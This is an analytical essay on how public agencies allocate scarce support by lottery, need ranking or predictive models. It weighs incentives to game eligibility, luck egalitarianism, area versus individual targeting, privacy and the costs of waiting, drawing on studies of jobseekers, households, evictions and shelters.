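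Incentives also depend on timing. An unexpected payment based on last year's tax records can't affect how much people earned that year. Once they expect the agency to do this again, they can expect this year's work to affect next year's payment.

### Ranking and the temptation to score lower

Indivisible support creates a sharper incentive to earn less. Suppose an agency gives 20 training places to the people with the lowest incomes, and the 20th-lowest earner makes £800 a month while the 21st makes £810. The 21st could gain a course worth £2,000 by earning £11 less. People far above the cut-off have no reason to change their earnings. A partial lottery around the cut-off roughly halves the reward for falling below any one threshold, but it creates two thresholds instead of one.

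People can also change their data without changing their circumstances. Suppose an agency pays households whose predicted consumption is below £60 a week, and its formula adds £8 for owning a cow. A household that scores £65 could lend its cow to a neighbour on the day of the visit and score £57. If half the households scoring £57 have done this, the average consumption of all households with that score is £61. The formula was accurate when the agency fitted it to survey data, but the households in that survey had nothing to gain by hiding assets.

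The agency could restrict the formula to facts that people can't easily change, such as age, sex and region. But these are the least useful for showing changes in someone's circumstances, and the law protects some of them. The agency could also keep the formula secret, but then the people it turns down couldn't check its decisions.

An agency that minimises inequality gives people an unusual incentive to understate how much they would gain from support, because a large gain can lose them a place. D lost the place to E because it would have raised D's holding by 6. If she could persuade the agency that it would raise her holding by only 2, she would get the place and still gain 6. Under worst-off-first ranking, she would have no reason to understate her gain, since the agency wouldn't consider the place's effects.

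In a lottery, candidates can manipulate only their eligibility. This advantage of equal treatment grows with the value of the support and with how easily candidates can change the data.

### People who squander support

Suppose two people hold 10 units each and an agency has 10 units to give out every year. The first person gambles away everything she has each year before the agency allocates its money. An agency that equalises current holdings will pay her all 10 units each time, so after five years she has received 50 and the other person nothing. Splitting the money equally each year would have given them 25 each.

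Counting past support as part of a person's holding would limit the difference. In the first year, the agency would still pay the gambler 10. In the second, it would count the 10 she had already received, treat the two people as equal, and pay them 5 each. After five years, she would have received 30 and the other person 20. But the rule would treat everyone who has lost money the same way, including someone whose house burned down.

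Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that come from luck but not to those that come from choice. Ronald Dworkin called the results of gambles people choose to take "option luck" and all other luck "brute luck". A lost bet is option luck, and a congenital illness is brute luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality, Dworkin would compensate people for brute luck through an imaginary insurance scheme, funded by taxes equal to the premiums people would pay if they didn't know their own circumstances.

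It is hard to say which inequalities are due to luck. In the first of a series of cases Parfit describes, goods fall from the sky onto some people and not others. In the second, people work equally hard on land of different quality. In the third, they work equally hard but have different talents. In the fourth, they have the same talents but some work harder. Many egalitarians accept only this last inequality as fair. But the ability to make an effort may itself be an inborn talent, which leaves only the decision to try. Some egalitarians would call that luck too, which brings them back to strict equality.

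### The cost of holding people responsible

To apply luck egalitarianism, an agency could add back whatever people lost through their own choices before comparing their holdings. Suppose C, who has 1, lost 3 by gambling. The agency would count her as holding 4, the same as B. If there are two places and support has the same effects as before, supporting A and B would then give the lowest Gini, instead of supporting A and C. Actual holdings would be 4, 7 and 1, the most unequal of the three possible results.

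Critics such as Elizabeth Anderson call this harsh because it abandons people to miseries they brought on themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that egalitarians who also hold other values can help anyone who is badly enough off, whatever the cause. The agency would then give a place to everyone below some minimum before considering responsibility. If the minimum is 2, C gets a place first, and the agency then chooses between A and B. This reply works, but it relies on a threshold taken from sufficiency, and the agency has to decide how high to set it. If the minimum is high, responsibility will hardly affect who gets a place.

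Anderson also objects to how the agency would have to treat the people it helps. It would need to collect personal information to classify their misfortunes, which would put citizens under state supervision and intrude on their private lives. People who qualify may also find the help stigmatising if it expresses pity for their bad luck. An agency that ignored the causes of poverty would need to know only how much people have.

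### Whether data can tell choice from luck

The economist John Roemer proposed separating effort from circumstance by sorting people into types according to their circumstances. He attributes a result to circumstance to the extent that people of that type can be expected to have it. For example, suppose jobseekers who care for a relative send an average of 4 applications a month and others send 12. A carer who sends 6 has done more than the average for her type, while a non-carer who sends 9 has done less. Comparing the raw numbers would suggest that the non-carer had tried harder.

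An agency could apply this idea by using a model to predict each person's income from her circumstances, treating the prediction as luck and the difference between predicted and actual income as the result of choice. But that difference also includes the effects of whatever the agency failed to record. If the model has an R² of 0.15, the agency would attribute 85% of the variation in incomes to people's own choices, including variation caused by an undiagnosed illness or an employer's bankruptcy. If better records raised the R² to 0.5, that share would fall to 50%, although nobody would have behaved differently.

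The opposite error is also possible. Occupation and education predict income well, but they partly reflect what people chose. If the agency counts them as circumstances, it treats some choices as luck, and if it leaves them out, it holds people responsible for the schools they went to. Even a detailed record may not separate choice from circumstance. A note that someone left her last job voluntarily doesn't show whether she was bored or had a sick child to look after.

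Kuppler and colleagues see the same difficulty with desert, since it is hard to find a reasonable basis for deserving more when nobody can separate luck from other causes. An agency therefore has to decide what to presume when it can't tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a presumption that people are responsible for their situation unless there is an adequate reason to think otherwise. For an agency working from records, it is safer to presume that they are not, because presuming responsibility penalises people for gaps in the data. In the earlier example, the model had an R² of 0.5 for salaried households and 0.15 for casual-work households. An agency that presumed responsibility would attribute 50% of the variation among salaried households to choice, and 85% among casual-work households. The second figure would be higher only because the agency knew less about casual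 workers.

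## Whether prediction does better than equal shares or a lottery

An agency could ignore the reasons for people's circumstances and give support to whoever has least. It would still have to identify those people, and a model with an R² of 0.15 leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. The agency could instead hold a lottery, give everyone the same amount, serve more people or support whole neighbourhoods. Most researchers who compare these options count how many of the worst-off get help or calculate how much total welfare rises, neither of which measures inequality.

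### How many of the worst-off a model finds

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied German jobseekers. Let β be the share of people who count as worst-off and α the share the agency can serve. The value of a system is the share of the worst-off whom it reaches:

V = P(served | among the worst-off β).

A place that goes to someone outside the worst-off group does not change V. A lottery reaches a share α of the worst-off. Perfect prediction reaches all of them if there are enough places, and α/β of them otherwise.

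The researchers used administrative records on the employment histories, benefits, training and demographics of 274,515 jobseekers, who had 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days each would last, up to two years. They then tested it on spells that began in 2015, because an agency launching a model like this that year would have had only older outcomes to train on. The model's R² was 0.15.

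German law counts people as long-term unemployed when they have been out of work for more than a year. About 15% of cases met this definition. The table shows the results for 1,000 jobseekers, 150 of whom will be out of work that long.

| Places | Found by a lottery | Found by the model | Found by perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 42 | 100 |
| 250 | 38 | 84 | 150 |
| 400 | 60 | about 113 | 150 |

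Allocating 100 places by the model's predictions reaches nearly three times as many long-term unemployed people as a lottery. But 58 of the places go to people who would have found work within a year, and 108 long-term unemployed people get nothing. To reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the agency needs 400 places, which is 25 percentage points more capacity than the 15% of people it is trying to reach. The extra capacity needed was about the same for other definitions of the worst-off.

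A much simpler model, a decision tree with at most four questions per person that fits on one sheet of paper, did almost as well. Its R² was 5% lower than the main model's, and it reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off.

These figures are good evidence that prediction finds people at risk better than chance. They are weaker evidence about equality, because V counts someone out of work for 13 months the same as someone out of work for two years. Time out of work is also a poor indicator of a person's savings or wages.

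### Better predictions or more places

An agency with money to spare could improve its model or pay for more places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with the prediction-access ratio, which comes from *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023):

PAR = (gain in V from raising α) / (gain in V from raising R²).

If the ratio is 2, adding places helps twice as much as improving the model, so the agency should add places unless doing so costs more than twice as much.

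To study the ratio mathematically, they assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves. The value is then

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of people into a cut-off on the standard bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation √R² both fall below their cut-offs. Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off 20%, has places for 20%, and uses a model with an R² of 0.25. The formula gives a V of 44%. Doubling the places to 40% raises V to 69%, while raising R² to 0.45 raises it only to 54%. The ratio is about 2.4.

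Better prediction matters most when R² is close to zero or close to one. Near zero, even a little information is a large improvement on a lottery. Near one, if there are exactly enough places for the worst-off, only the remaining prediction errors keep the agency from reaching all of them. Between these extremes, small increases in capacity usually help more than small improvements in prediction. The ratio of the gain from added capacity to the gain from better prediction is at least 1 whenever R² lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50% of people, and the agency has no more places than there are worst-off people. The ratio becomes very large when places are extremely scarce.

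The German data broadly followed this pattern. With the trained model as the starting point, adding places for another 10% of jobseekers usually did more than raising R² by 0.1. Better prediction did more than adding places when the starting point was a lottery and the agency could serve at least 10% of jobseekers.

This doesn't help an official who has 20 places and can't create more. The comparison also favours extra places because V doesn't measure who else gets them. If the agency served everyone, V would be 100% without any prediction.

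*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* drops the bell-curve assumption and computes such trade-offs from data. One case study uses a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a cash programme. An agency can spend money on $100 transfers or on short $13 surveys that let it predict which households are poorest.

The best balance depended on what the planner valued. When she counted the poor households reached, a programme that surveyed 20% of households and paid 5% was already spending its money well. The researchers then used an objective from the economists Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken, in which a transfer b to a household consuming w is worth

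((w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ), with ρ = 3.

Under this formula, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 as to one living on $1,000. The planner should now spend more on surveys, because it matters which poor households she reaches. The formula is a version of the priority view, so it still doesn't penalise inequality as such.

The same paper also examined which records on German jobseekers were worth collecting. Nearly all the useful information came from their past dealings with the employment agency, and adding job histories and other details helped little.

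### When finding the worst-off makes people more equal

A simple calculation shows how accurate a prediction has to be to reduce inequality. Suppose the agency gives an amount t to a share α of people, and that those it leaves out have on average g more than those it serves. The variance of holdings changes by

α(1 − α)(t² − 2tg).

The support therefore reduces the variance only if t is less than twice g. The same limit applied when the agency chose between filling a place and leaving it empty. In a large lottery, g is about zero, so any payment to the winners raises the variance. Paying everyone the same amount leaves it unchanged.

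In the earlier example, monthly incomes average £1,000 with a standard deviation of £300. If the agency picks the 20% of people with the lowest predicted incomes and its model has an R² of 0.15, their incomes are on average £203 lower than everyone else's. With perfect predictions, the difference would be £525. The table compares four ways of spending the same money.

| Who gets the money | Standard deviation after payments of £200 | Standard deviation after payments of £600 |
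|---|---|---|
| A fifth of people, by lottery | £310 | £384 |
| Everyone, in equal shares (£40 or £120) | £300 | £300 |
| The poorest fifth according to the model | £289 | £329 |
| The poorest fifth in fact | £251 | £216 |

The model does better than the lottery in both cases, as any model would if the people it picked were actually poorer on average. It does better than equal shares only when the payment is below £407. Above that, so many recipients overtake people who had been no better off that incomes end up further apart than before the payments.

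With cash, the agency can avoid this by making smaller payments to more people. If it splits the larger budget into payments of £200 for the 60% with the lowest predicted incomes, the standard deviation falls to £286, which is lower than under equal shares. It can't split a training course in the same way. If the course adds £600 a month to a person's income, allocating places with a weak model leaves incomes less equal than offering no course, though more equal than a lottery does.

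The calculation also shows why V is a poor guide to equality. With payments of £200, V rises with every additional person served, but the standard deviation is lowest, at £285, when the agency serves half the population. Serving 80% reduces inequality as much as serving 20%, because leaving out only the fifth predicted to be richest has the same effect as paying only the fifth predicted to be poorest. These figures measure absolute differences. A relative measure of inequality would also fall as the average rose.

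### Paying everyone

Equal payments also save the agency the cost of finding out who is poor. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* uses a figure of 27.3 million households for Ethiopia, so paying each one $20 would cost $546 million. If the agency first surveyed every household at $13 each, it would have $191 million of that budget left, enough to pay $100 to 7% of them. If it surveyed only a fifth, it could pay 17%, but it would know nothing about the rest. Surveys compare less unfavourably if the agency can use the results for several years.

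Gaps in the data are common. A review of poverty registers in low- and middle-income countries found that the median register covers 21% of households, ranging from under 1% in Belize to over 99% in Argentina. In the simulation, a household without a survey gets the average prediction for the whole population. A very poor household without a survey would therefore rank behind every surveyed household with a below-average prediction, whereas an equal payment would reach it.

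The simulation also compared large payments to a few households with small payments to many, assuming surveys of 20% of households and the formula with ρ = 3. The large payments did more good when the budget was small, and the small payments did more good when it was large. These results cover only total welfare under one formula. They come from a survey rather than a programme, so they can't show whether households would change their behaviour to qualify.

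### Choosing areas instead of people

An agency could also use averages, sending support to the schools or neighbourhoods with the most people in difficulty without predicting anything about individuals. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares this approach with individual prediction. In its model, each person has a welfare level between 0 and 1. Support raises that level by a fixed amount δ, up to the maximum of 1, so people above 1 − δ gain less than δ. The agency wants the largest total gain. It can either pay a fixed price to predict everyone's welfare and serve the people with the lowest welfare first, or serve the areas with the smallest share of well-off people.

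In the simplest version, the agency serves everyone in each area it chooses. The shares of well-off people are spread evenly around an average ρ̄, from ρ̄(1 − g) to ρ̄(1 + g), where g now measures how much areas differ. Each pound then achieves at least this fraction of the most it could achieve:

1 − ρ̄ + gρ̄(1 − B/C),

where B is the budget and C is the cost of serving everyone. A lottery would achieve 1 − ρ̄, and the rest is the gain from knowing which areas are worst off.

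Suppose half of all people are well off, and that perfect predictions cost 2% of what it would cost to serve everyone.

| Share of well-off people in each area | Budget as a share of C | Lottery | Worst-off areas first | Individual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 10% | 50% | 86% | 80% |
| 10% to 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 96% |
| 40% to 60% | 10% | 50% | 59% | 80% |
| 40% to 60% | 4% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

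Knowing a person's area helps most when areas differ greatly. Individual prediction does better with a large budget, partly because the predictions then cost only a small share of it. The full model also assumes that local staff, such as teachers, can pass over most of the best-off people in their own area, which makes area allocation more efficient. Shirali and colleagues conclude that individual prediction does better than area allocation only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high.

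One illustration of this uses household incomes in eight school districts around Los Angeles and assumes that prediction takes a fifth of the budget. Serving the poorest districts produced a larger total gain than individual prediction. The same was true in a set of New York districts, where inequality between districts was almost twice as high. In Utah, where it was about half the Los Angeles level, individual prediction produced the larger gain.

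The result depends heavily on the model's goal. Because support adds the same amount to anyone below the cap, raising someone from 0.1 counts no more than raising someone from 0.6. For example, suppose school P has four pupils at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and school Q has four at 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Support adds 0.3, and the agency can afford either four places, or three places and a prediction for every pupil. Serving all of school P adds 1.2, while serving the three worst-off pupils adds 0.9. But serving the three worst-off leaves less inequality, with a Gini of 0.15 rather than 0.18, because serving school P gives nothing to the pupil at 0.3 in school Q. An agency that wants equality should therefore pay for the predictions in this example.

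### Evidence from schools and evictions

Since 2012, Wisconsin's public schools have used a system that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out. The state wanted to reduce racial disparities in achievement and raise graduation rates among underserved pupils. According to Shirali and colleagues, a 2023 study of the system found little improvement from targeting individual pupils, even though the predictions were accurate. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites the published version of the same study as showing that such a system can deliver much of its value without predicting each pupil's risk. If a pupil's school is already a good guide to her chances, the state can direct help to the schools that need it. The evidence concerns graduation, so it doesn't show whether the system made pupils' prospects more or less equal overall.

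Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reached the opposite conclusion about preventing evictions. Using records and risk scores for 26,770 residential properties in and around St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States, they simulated two ways of sending out outreach workers. The workers either visited every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions or went only to properties with high predicted risk. The simulation assumed that travelling between neighbourhoods took more resources than travelling within one.

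Targeting individual properties reached more evictions in almost every comparison. If a visit reduces the chance of eviction by 30% and the budget is enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, visiting high-risk properties would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood visits came close only when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods was extremely expensive, and workers had to visit the riskiest properties first.

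Part of the explanation is that evictions are rare. In the county, 24.7% of high-risk properties had an eviction over the three months tested, compared with 0.5% of the others, so workers who visit every property waste most of their time. Risk was also spread much more widely than the city's segregation suggests. Mashiat and colleagues add that the earlier model leaves out travel costs and assumes that staff already know which people in an area are doing well.

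The best choice therefore depends on how well an area's average identifies the people in difficulty, which an agency can check before it decides. But counting prevented evictions doesn't measure inequality between tenants. A policy that reaches the most evictions may leave out some neighbourhoods altogether. The researchers say the agency and the people affected should consider this.

### The cost of individual data

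*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) extends the model of areas and individuals to include privacy. Jacobsen and Kohli question the assumption that local staff know at no cost who is well off, so in their model the agency serves everyone in an area it selects. The agency can also pay to measure people's welfare one at a time, and λ is the cost of measuring one person divided by the cost of helping one.

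For large populations, their bounds favour areas over individuals when λ exceeds

s × ρ̄(1 − G) / (1 − ρ̄(1 − G)),

where s is the share of people the agency could serve if it spent nothing on data, ρ̄ is the average share of well-off people, and G is the Gini coefficient of that share across areas. If s is 20% and ρ̄ is 50%, the limit is about 0.11 when G is 0.3 and 0.16 when G is 0.1. If a $13 survey revealed exactly how poor a household was, and the support was worth $100, λ would be 0.13. The agency should then choose areas in the more unequal case and individuals in the more equal one. When measuring someone costs as much as helping them, areas always do better.

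Some agencies instead hold data on everyone, such as mobile-phone records, and survey a sample to learn how the data relate to poverty. Measuring people is then a smaller part of the cost, and the predictability of their welfare matters more. Averaging over an area partly cancels out individual errors, so choosing areas rather than individuals is safer when predictions are poor.

Support targeted at individuals can also reveal private facts about them. If only poor people receive a payment, anyone who sees a neighbour receive it learns that she is poor. Jacobsen and Kohli cite research in rural Togo on the shame and jealousy this can cause. They apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person. In their method, the agency adds random noise to its count of how many people fall below each welfare level, uses the noisy count to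 set a cut-off, and tells each person separately whether she qualifies. It sets the cut-off slightly low to avoid overspending, which leaves some places unused.

In a large population, this loss is negligible compared with the number of people served, and so is the loss from adding noise to area averages. Privacy of this kind therefore gives an agency little reason to prefer one method over the other. But it protects only the allocation, and the agency still has to collect and hold the data. A lottery among all residents would reveal nothing about the winners except that they won.

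Agencies may also need less data than they think. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) considers an agency that divides people into M groups and wants to help the groups that would gain most. Estimating each group's gain to within ε takes a sample on the order of M/ε², but choosing an almost optimal allocation usually takes only about M/ε. With 50 groups and an ε of 0.1, the samples would be roughly 5,000 and 500 people, ignoring constant factors. Coarse estimates are enough because mistakes about groups close to the cut-off reduce the total gain only slightly. The result applies to agencies that maximise the total gain. An agency that minimises the Gini also needs to know how far each group would move, so it may need a larger sample.

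### The cost of waiting

Predictions usually improve as an agency observes people for longer, but the people at greatest risk may lose their homes or jobs in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models this trade-off. Each person has a fixed probability p of failing in each period, for example by being evicted, and the agency can no longer help those who have failed. In each period, the agency sees one more signal, such as a missed rent payment, about everyone who remains.

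An immediate lottery can prevent more evictions than perfect prediction that comes three months later. Suppose 50 tenants each have a 40% chance of eviction every month and another 50 have a 5% chance. The agency can protect 20 of them completely for the rest of a six-month period. If it holds a lottery on the first day, it prevents about 12 evictions on average. If it waits three months and then knows exactly who is at high risk, only about 11 of the 50 high-risk tenants are still in their homes, and it prevents about 10 evictions.

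Waiting can even make the ranking itself worse. High-risk people are the easiest to tell apart from the rest, and they leave first. The paper shows that the ranking at time t can improve in the next period only if

Var(p)/(1 − E(p))² − (a term that shrinks as t grows) < (a constant)/t,

where the mean and variance are those of the people who remain. The right-hand side falls over time because each new signal adds less. A high variance, meaning that people's risks are very unequal, makes the condition harder to meet. In the paper's analysis of an agency that must spend its whole budget at once, high inequality and a large budget both favour acting early.

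The results concern how much harm the agency prevents, and come from a model rather than a real programme. They also suggest that an agency could be misled if it measures equality only among its current candidates. In the example, the remaining tenants have more similar risks after three months than at the start, but only because most of the high-risk tenants have been evicted. The agency should also count the people who have left.

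### Relative gaps when places are scarce

An agency that ranks people must also consider how its ranking affects different groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* compares two ways of prioritizing some categories of people. Under a hierarchical rule, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and draws lots within the category where places run out. Under a weighted rule, each category gets a fixed share of the places. The paper calculates what fraction of each social group would receive support as the budget changes.

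The paper illustrates the result with October 2024 counts of people in the shelters of a large North American city, divided into families and single adults, and into refugee claimants and others. The hierarchical rule puts families first, which favors refugee claimants because they are more likely to be in families. When there is housing for 5% of people, or 468 places, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others get it. The absolute gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee claimant is 26% more likely to be housed. When the agency instead reserves 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, the relative gap falls to 13%.

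While there are too few places for all the families, the relative gap depends only on what fraction of each group is in a family, so it stays the same whatever the budget. It shrinks once single adults start to receive places, and a small increase in the budget can then shrink it sharply if almost nobody in one group is in a family. For example, if 40% of one group and 1% of another receive support, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. Raising both rates by one percentage point reduces that to about 20 times, while the absolute gap remains 39 points.

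A lottery would give each group the same 5% chance, although the paper doesn't model one. But the relative gap looks alarming partly because it compares chances of success. The chances of missing out are 94.5% for refugees and 95.6% for others, a relative gap of only about 1%. Absolute gaps avoid this problem, which also arose earlier in the choice between chances of work and chances of unemployment.

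Neither figure shows whether people's holdings become more equal. If families have less than single adults, putting them first may reduce inequality, and the gap between refugees and others would be a side effect of helping people who have less. Otherwise, the gap is harder to justify. The shelter counts don't record what people have, so the agency would need other data to tell whether families have less.
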